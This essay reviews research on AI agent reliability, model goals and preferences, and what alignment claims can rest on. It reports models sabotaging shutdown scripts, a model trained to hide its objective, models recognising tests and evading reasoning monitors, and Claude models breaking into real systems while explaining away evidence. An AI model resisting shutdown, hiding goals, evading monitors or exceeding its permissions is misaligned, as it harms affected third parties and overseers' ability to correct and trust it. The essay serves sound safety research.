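Average success rates don't distinguish the two kinds of failure. Suppose one model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves each task half the time. Both succeed in 50% of runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the probability that several runs of the same task all succeed. For five runs, this is 50% for the first model and about 3% for the second. The paper also investigates ambiguous instructions as a cause of inconsistency. A model that interprets an instruction differently each time may be pursuing a clear goal in every run.

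*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) looks at how closely models follow the sequences of tools that successful runs tend to share. Across 11 model families, adherence to these sequences varied most in tasks where a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. It varied less when the model always failed, which suggests that the model consistently took a wrong approach. In the mixed cases, runs drifted gradually from the successful approach instead of failing because of one early mistake. The paper attributes this to randomness in how the models choose their words and actions, assuming that nothing else differs systematically between runs.

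A model can vary its behaviour and still pursue its goal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent an agent's outcomes are separately from how consistent its actions are. A model that reaches the same outcome through different actions fits a goal description at least as well as one that repeats a fixed routine.

Newer models also seem better at keeping to a stated goal under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this in a simulation where models had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits by trading shares. Earlier work had found that pressure over a long run could make models drift from their instructions. Most of the recent models resisted this pressure, though the preceding context could still condition them to drift. A model's general tendency to put higher-ranking instructions first was a poor predictor of whether it would resist, so developers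 have to test for drift directly.

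## Which goals, if any, language models have of their own

When a prompt assigns a model a goal, an observer can compare the model's behaviour with that goal. Many worries about AI systems concern goals that nobody assigned, such as valuing some people's lives above others' or wanting to keep running. Researchers look for such goals either by offering a model many choices and checking whether one set of preferences explains its picks, or by taking a single worrying behaviour and comparing explanations of it.

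### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a coffee mug to the discovery of a new fundamental particle. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times with each outcome listed first.

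They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a parrot has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a mug has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the language model should choose the parrot Φ(1) = 84% of the time. The researchers adjusted the means and standard deviations to match the observed choices, then tested them on pairs they had held back.

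For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of those pairs. Mazeika and colleagues added in a later version of the paper that the figure was 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples contained a preference cycle, such as choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes.

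These utilities are a nontrivial goal description, because two numbers per outcome, fitted to about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, predict choices that were not used in the fitting. But a coherent ranking need not be a goal. A shop's price list ranks goods without any cycles, yet it has no goals. A model that had learned how people usually rate outcomes, and reported that rating when asked, would also fit a utility function very well. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more. They suspect that this comes from overlapping training data, as one would expect if the models had learned common opinions.

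The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the ranking carries over to a different kind of question, though the model still only states a choice.

The most disturbing finding was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked it to make that trade. The researchers fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculated which numbers would have equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is

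N₁ / N₂ = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a )

With a = 0.5 and a difference of 1.15 between the two values of b, the rate is about 10. If the model responded half as strongly to the number of people saved, so that a = 0.25, the same difference between countries would give a rate of about 100. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries combined with a weak response to the number of people saved. The preference is still concerning, but we know less about it than the ratio suggests.

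### Position, wording and context

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option came first. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice no longer depended on the order. They conclude that always picking the same letter is how models express indifference when they have to choose. They therefore average the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 preference. Averaging improved the fit for many models.

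Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat the same habit as a form of incoherence. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. With questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67), and the correlation was still −0.60 without six models that strongly favoured one position. With professional tasks, excluding seven such models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from weaker models picking a letter regardless of the task. Such a model has no stable ranking of those tasks, but its choices don't show that it has conflicting preferences either.

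Changing the wording of a question seems to matter less when the situation it describes stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typos, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes.

Changes in the described situation can have large effects on a model's choices. In a shopping experiment in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a cue that suggested pleasure as after one that suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36%. The treat effect can be consistent, because a luxury may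 be worth more as a treat (state-dependent utility). The gift card effect is harder to justify, although people behave in a similar way.

Models' numerical judgements can also be inconsistent. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should accept about $10 to swap the first for the second. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate such figures for a person who had described their tastes, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result casts more doubt on their judgements of value than on any goals of their own.

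### Whether the preferences guide what models do

A preference is more like a goal if it affects behaviour outside the questions used to measure it. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, each model chose between a task and a version twice as long, and had to do the one it chose. For the same length of output, models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words, than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was wider in more capable models. All 20 models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the fitted preferences imply a model would choose such a question about 14% of the time.

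Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent" because developers have no obvious reason to train models to avoid tedious work. They could not trace where the preferences came from because they had no access to the models before fine-tuning. Models almost always preferred questions in the "leisure" category, which the researchers designed to elicit the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they like. The models may enjoy abstract reflection in some sense, or they may choose the prompts whose answers they would most readily produce.

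Other evidence suggests that models' answers to questions about their preferences predict their actions poorly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that utilities inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of several games, where neither planning ahead nor discounting can affect the choice. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves.

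Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low, such as saving 1,000 people of a particular nationality from a terminal illness. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

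| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the writing, even though the models could write better when told to try. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that affect behaviour elsewhere. Alternatively, the models may have had the preferences but not believed the sponsor was real. The harmful causes were equally fictional and still lowered the quality of the work, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop may be a trained reaction to certain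 words. More capable models, which Zhou and Ackerman did not test because of the cost, might also respond differently.

### Models that interfere with being shut down

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, but cautioned that this did not show models actively resisting such changes. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found evidence of something like resistance. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

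*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted being shut down. How often they resisted depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Surprisingly, they obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which usually contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

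There are at least three ways to describe such a model. It may want to keep running, it may want to finish the maths, or it may be trying to do what the user asked without knowing which instruction has priority. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to tell these descriptions apart in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a command to fetch each problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to make the next request immediately, which meant losing its chance to submit. The researchers ran each of the following versions 1,000 times.

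| Version | Strong wish to survive predicts | Strong wish to finish predicts | Confusion over priority predicts | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | Resistance | Resistance | Mixed behaviour | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | Resistance | Resistance | Mixed behaviour | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown has priority over all other instructions | Resistance | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |
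| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | Resistance | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | Resistance | Compliance | Compliance | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. The researchers counted anything except an immediate request as a failure to comply, including submitting answers early or saving work, so the 7% in the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In the second version, some failures were more serious, such as trying to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in that version, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

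The results are strong evidence against the models having a wish to survive, or to finish the task, that overrides clear instructions in this setting. They don't establish how the models would respond to other prompts. Palisade had also tried clarifying its instructions, but this did not eliminate the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs.

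A weak wish to survive that gives way to explicit instructions would fit every row. One commenter on the post argued that this kind of description is better than confusion. On this view, the model recognises that a shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal, but gives more weight to a direct order. The commenter worried that developers cannot write an order against every harmful step that would help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the model need only have noticed that this shutdown would interrupt this task. The model might also have learned a general tendency to preserve itself in training, but the experiment gave no evidence of one. The commenter answered that reasoning from a particular task to avoiding shutdown was the worrying kind, since it applies to many other tasks.

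They disagree mainly about how far the behaviour would generalise, and less about what Gemini did. The last row is informative because the task gives no reason to resist there, which leaves only survival. Testing the commenter's view would require situations where some other unwanted step helps with the task and no instruction mentions that step.

The experiment also leaves it unclear what the model believed. In the first version, Gemini's reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs where it failed to comply. In the second version, which had fewer failures, the share rose to 89%. A model may resist because it thinks it is supposed to outwit the shutdown, without wanting to survive, and one that does want to survive may comply because it thinks the threat is fake. The perfect compliance in the fourth row is therefore weaker evidence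 than it looks.

### Reflex, strategy and role-play

The same uncertainty affects research on deception. A detector for deceptive AI systems has to be tested on examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are lacking. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome, so the correct label depends on what the model believes and wants, as well as on what it writes.

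An observer generally needs to know two of three things, beliefs, goals and behaviour, to infer the third, as with the world models that Richens and colleagues recovered. With a language model, the observer sees only the behaviour and has to guess the beliefs and the goals. Suppose a model tells a user that a bridge is safe, after describing it as unsafe in another conversation. It may be trying to mislead the user, but Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, so the second answer may be honest. They think that attributing beliefs and goals to current models is difficult at best, and that there may sometimes be no fact that settles the matter.

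They also distinguish conditioned deception from strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, who thought it needed the toilet, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If the dog keeps whining at a clearly sceptical owner, that suggests a conditioned response. An animal trying to change the owner's mind would give up or try something else. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably reacting to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

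Smith and colleagues' hardest example is a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides on the loans. The training rewards favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor doesn't penalise. It could be planning to hide the bias or could have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues would guess that it is a habit, but they would want to change the model's beliefs about its situation and see whether its summaries changed. This test resembles Kenton and colleagues' criterion, under which a system is an agent if its policy would change if the effects of its actions changed.

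Role-play can make it hard to tell whether a model has a goal of its own. Most chatbots tend not to deceive, so researchers often place them in fictional scenarios that encourage deception. A model that deceives in such a scenario may intend to deceive, or it may only be following an instruction to play a part, like an actor who plays a liar without intending to deceive the audience. These two descriptions predict different behaviour once the fiction ends, but they can predict the same harm during it if the model has access to real email accounts or files.

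In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that research into whether AI systems secretly pursue goals risks repeating the mistakes of attempts, mostly in the 1970s, to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. The shutdown experiments show why anecdotes need to be checked with controls. A transcript of a model disabling a script suggests a survival instinct to many readers, and researchers could show that the behaviour depended on the task only by running a version in which the task was already finished.

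### The model and the characters it plays

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have desires. On one view, which Lederman and Mahowald call bibliotechnism, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, and transmits what people have written without wanting anything. Some object that models write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from older text. They think the view is harder to defend when a model invents a name for something new and then uses it. The name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier text, because nobody had used it for that thing. It is simpler to explain such cases by crediting the model with limited beliefs, desires and intentions, so anyone who takes interpretationism seriously should count them as evidence that models have these states.

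This argument supports only modest desires, such as wanting to refer to something. *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, which Lederman later wrote with Simon Goldstein, takes up the wider question, again from an interpretationist standpoint. On that view, a desire to help the user is a strong candidate because attributing it helps predict something about almost every conversation. By contrast, the preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured did not predict how well the models wrote. A description of the models as wanting to help would have to mention, as an exception, the avoidance of unwelcome truths that Wang and colleagues found.

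In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world on every leading theory of representation they consider. One example is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests plans of action, but their outputs must be stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. The effects of gift cards and option order are reasons to doubt this. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that language models may differ so much from familiar minds that no fact determines how the concepts of belief and desire apply to them.

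If there is a goal, it is not obvious whether it belongs to the language model, the chatbot built on it, or a character the model is playing. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to attribute representations to the underlying model and dispositions to act to the chatbot. A single model can also play many characters. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those fitted to its answers as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at 0.13 with those fitted to its answers as Donald Trump. A fitted utility function therefore describes a model under a particular prompt. The helpful assistant that users normally meet may be another character, though a heavily trained one.

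The characters a model plays share some representations inside the network. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of two models to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. They found a direction in the activations that tracked these preferences as prompts changed, and in one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, pushing the activations along it changed the choices. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted and steered the choices of other characters, including an evil one whose preferences were mostly the reverse of the assistant's.

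This suggests that the network has a mechanism for ranking options that its characters partly share, and that the character determines which options rank highly. In terms of the planners that stored a table of rewards, the network would correspond to the planning procedure and the character to the table. The division is approximate, because only some of the information carried over between characters.

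The network's policy covers every possible prompt, so a description of the network's own goal would also have to predict which character appears after each one. "Play the character that the prompt calls for" predicts the character fairly well, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what that character will want.

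## What claims that an AI system is aligned can rest on

Someone who calls an AI system aligned may be making any of three claims. A *record claim* is that the system behaved well where people tested it. A *forecast* is that it will behave well in a stated range of new situations. A *goal claim* is that it pursues a good goal. In CoinRun, agents were trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Before anyone moved the coin, the record claim was true, and it was also correct to forecast that the agents would behave well on new levels with the coin at the right-hand end. But it would have been wrong to forecast that they would behave well with the coin elsewhere, or to claim that their goal was to reach the coin.

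Claims about a system's record are the easiest to support, but they can still be wrong. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, and reported three. It later found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The number of runs also matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no such actions.

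If new situations are like the tested ones, we can forecast a system's behavior from statistics alone. After 1,000 clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, though that would still allow almost 3,000 failures in a million uses. If the new situations are different, we also have to assume something about what will carry over. A claim about the system's goal can supply that assumption, which is why people want to make such claims.

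A forecast can be tested only if its range is specified. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more concrete evidence than check the claims as they stand.

### The sceptical argument

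The results on uniqueness suggest an argument against goal claims:

1. The evidence fits a good goal and a bad goal equally well.
2. The two goals lead to different behaviour where people will use the system.
3. Evidence that fits two descriptions equally well gives no reason to prefer either.
4. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that the system's goal is good.

If any goal is allowed, the first premise is trivially true. A chess program might be trying to win until next Tuesday and to lose from then on. Nobody doubts chess programs for this reason, so the premise is worrying only when training could plausibly have produced the bad goal. Training could plausibly produce some such goals, like running to the end of the level or following a reward tag. In an example closer to alignment, Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the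 companies' alignment benchmarks.

A plausible bad goal may not fit a system's test results as well as the intended goal does. If the system would have to hide the bad goal to pass the tests, and is poor at hiding things, we would expect it to fail some of them. Passing them all would then be evidence that it doesn't have that goal.

The second premise depends on how people will use the system. Two goals are equally safe if they differ only at discount factors or in environments that never come up. But a general-purpose assistant meets situations that nobody listed in advance, and an agent's past behaviour does not limit how it might respond to an unspecified change.

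The third premise is correct, but the conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Suppose that before any tests we give a probability of 0.3 to a good goal, 0.1 to a bad goal that would pass every test, and 0.6 to bad goals that would fail. If the system passes, the probability of the good goal rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the tests are considerable evidence for it. But the good goal is still only three times as likely as the bad goal that passes, as it was before the tests. The sceptic is right that the tests cannot change this ratio, and improving it requires some other kind of evidence.

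### Replies to the argument

One reply is to accept that several descriptions fit equally well and check that all of them are acceptable. If a householder wants a mouse to stay out of the kitchen, and both the cheese and the corner are in the living room, it doesn't matter which one the mouse is after. This works only if the list of fitting descriptions is limited. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows that every possible goal fits unless the observer assumes something about the agent's competence, and that includes goals that would take the mouse into the kitchen.

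A claim that a system is aligned can also rest on evidence about its training or internal workings. Evidence about training can change the odds between two goals before any test begins, as it did for the models trained on text about either rule-following or profit-seeking dispatchers. It can also be inconclusive. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of a habit it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Examples of the habit appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment did reduce the habit on a separate test.

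The remaining reply is to restrict where the system operates, so that it never encounters situations in which the two goals diverge. The claim of alignment then rests on the restrictions, which are usually easier to inspect than the goal but can also fail. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also checked its other safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth, and found that the filters that ship with one of its public models would have blocked all three. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Such a monitor has the same problem it is meant to avoid, because it relies on the system's own account of its beliefs.

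### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can rarely check whether they have identified a model's goal correctly, because nobody knows the right answer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, in which researchers chose the goal themselves. They trained a language model to do whatever reward models rate highly, whether or not users would like it. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to avoid revealing its objective.

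The model also exploited flaws on the list that this later training had left out. The goal of pleasing reward models predicts this, but a set of separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not. The researchers had therefore checked that their description was better than the most obvious alternative.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data all found it. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective.

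This result is encouraging for anyone with full access, and it fits the view that behaviour alone leaves too many possible objectives. But one failed team is little evidence about what prompting can achieve. The successful teams could also find the documents describing the objective that the researchers had used to put it into the model. Other auditors may lack that advantage, because an objective that arose by accident from millions of scored answers might leave no such documents. Because the exercise used only one model, it also couldn't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

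### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested could pursue a bad goal and still pass, which makes the sceptical argument's first premise much more plausible. Suppose a model with a bad goal behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves whenever it doesn't. The table shows its chance of passing every test, assuming its failures to recognise tests are independent.

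| Share of tests it recognises | Chance of passing 100 tests | Chance of passing 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00003 | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A thousand clean tests would nearly rule out a model that recognises 99% of tests, but if the model recognises 99.9%, they raise the earlier odds only from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1. Treating the tests as independent is also generous. If they all share a giveaway, such as an implausibly tidy set of files, a thousand tests may provide little more evidence than one.

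Developers now regularly see signs that models can tell when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore less reassuring than it used to be. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes audits whose main case studies came from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition.

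A model can recognise tests without having a bad goal, just as a person who notices a driving examiner in the passenger seat may drive exactly as usual. But the test is less informative once the model or driver recognises it, whether or not they behave differently as a result.

Models can also make the opposite mistake of taking a real situation for a test. Anthropic built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate doesn't show whether they would always stop before harming a real person.

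### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings, covering Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. Together, the claims amount to a forecast that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the previous report rated this risk "very low".

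One of the eight comes close to a goal claim, namely that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is unknown to Anthropic and present across a wide range of inputs. (An earlier Anthropic risk report was more direct, with a heading that began "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals".) Anthropic supports the newer claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. The sceptical argument applies to the tests, because they are behavioural evidence, but Anthropic does not rely on them alone.

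Much of the case depends on another of the claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate them. If they lack this ability, a model with a seriously bad goal would probably have been detected by now, and the parts of the record that show no bad behaviour are evidence of a good goal. If they have it, the record again fits a good goal and a bad one equally well. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Either would weaken several of the other claims.

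The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

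One can consistently accept the forecast and reject the support for the goal claim. A system that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one whatever its goal is, so any description of its goal that fits is acceptable as far as that outcome is concerned. This argument has to be made again for each more capable model, and it doesn't cover lesser harms, such as the break-ins.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though they state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it relied partly on another kind of evidence, the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. This is a record claim about real use instead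 of tests, so it matters less whether the model can recognize when it is being tested. However, ordinary users seldom give a model the access it would need to do serious damage.

### Claims that a system is misaligned

The sceptical argument applies equally to claims that a system is misaligned. If bad behaviour fits both a bad goal and a good goal combined with a false belief, it gives no reason to prefer the bad goal. The models that sabotaged a shutdown looked as if they wanted to survive, but they no longer looked that way once researchers clarified the instructions.

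Behavior alone can neither prove nor refute a claim about a system's goal, but it can refute a forecast of what the system will do. One harmful act refutes the forecast that a system will never act harmfully, whatever goal lay behind the act, though no number of harmless acts can prove that forecast. People can therefore decide to stop using a system after an incident without knowing what it was trying to do. They do need to know this to repair it, because correcting a false belief will not help if the system would have done the same thing without that belief.

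The four Claude incidents show how hard it is to tell these apart. During cybersecurity exercises, the models were supposed to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have mistaken the real targets for part of the simulation. It also wrote to Congress that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint about the letter and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

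In September Anthropic withdrew its July account and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal the actions, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task.

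### Which rival descriptions the evidence excluded

Anthropic got its best evidence by choosing points in the transcripts, editing what the models had just seen, and rerunning them from there. Much like moving the coin, this changes the situation as it appears to the model. The table compares four descriptions of Mythos 5, whose case worried Anthropic most.

| Description | What it predicts | What happened |
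|---|---|---|
| It weighed the evidence fairly and concluded that the targets were simulated | Stronger signs of a real target should make it stop | The signs changed what it wrote, but hardly changed what it did |
| It was indifferent to whether the targets were real | Even being told outright should make no difference | It abandoned the original plan in every rerun |
| It wanted to do damage for its own sake | It should do damage that doesn't help with the task | It never stopped trying to solve the exercise |
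| It pursued the task and explained away inconvenient evidence | It should continue until the evidence is undeniable | It did |

At one decision point, Mythos 5 wrote in about 11% of reruns that the target might be real. Adding signs of a real system raised that share to about 88%, but the share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45%. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its steps. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, so an honest mistake is a poor explanation of why it didn't.

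Describing the model as completely indifferent fits the evidence no better. When an added line explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original plan, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Different descriptions fit the other models. An internal research model broke into outside systems after its assigned target had shut down. When Anthropic reran it from that point with a permitted way to abandon the task, it abandoned the task within four steps every time. That is strong evidence that the model did not want to attack for its own sake, at least at that stage, and suggests that it continued partly because it had no way to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model went ahead much less often when given added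 clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour depended heavily on a belief about permission.

The absence of concealment is evidence only against goals that would have required concealment, such as a long-term plan that the operators would have stopped. A model whose only goal was a high score on the exercise would have had little reason to hide anything. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. The effect is small and comes from questions asked afterwards, but it suggests that the model's statements depended somewhat on who would read them. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's beliefs from its activations supported the same conclusion, though Anthropic regards them as inconclusive on their own.

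The reruns have weaknesses too. They began partway through, with the model's earlier misconduct still in its context, and a model may tend to continue what it has been doing. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. This tendency therefore explains part of the behaviour without reference to the task.

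Even if these models are correctly described as reckless, whether they had misaligned goals depends on the definition. A model whose goal is to solve its exercise, and which gives too little weight to anyone it harms in doing so, has no secret plan. But its goal is not good either, so a claim that it is aligned because of its goals would be false.

When Mythos 5 stopped after learning that a target was real, it may have been avoiding harm to people or avoiding a breach of the rules of the exercise. The edited transcripts barely distinguish these explanations, because a real target was always outside the rules. Anthropic could distinguish them in a simulation by telling the model that a target belongs to an uninvolved stranger but that the rules allow an attack, provided that the model believed it.
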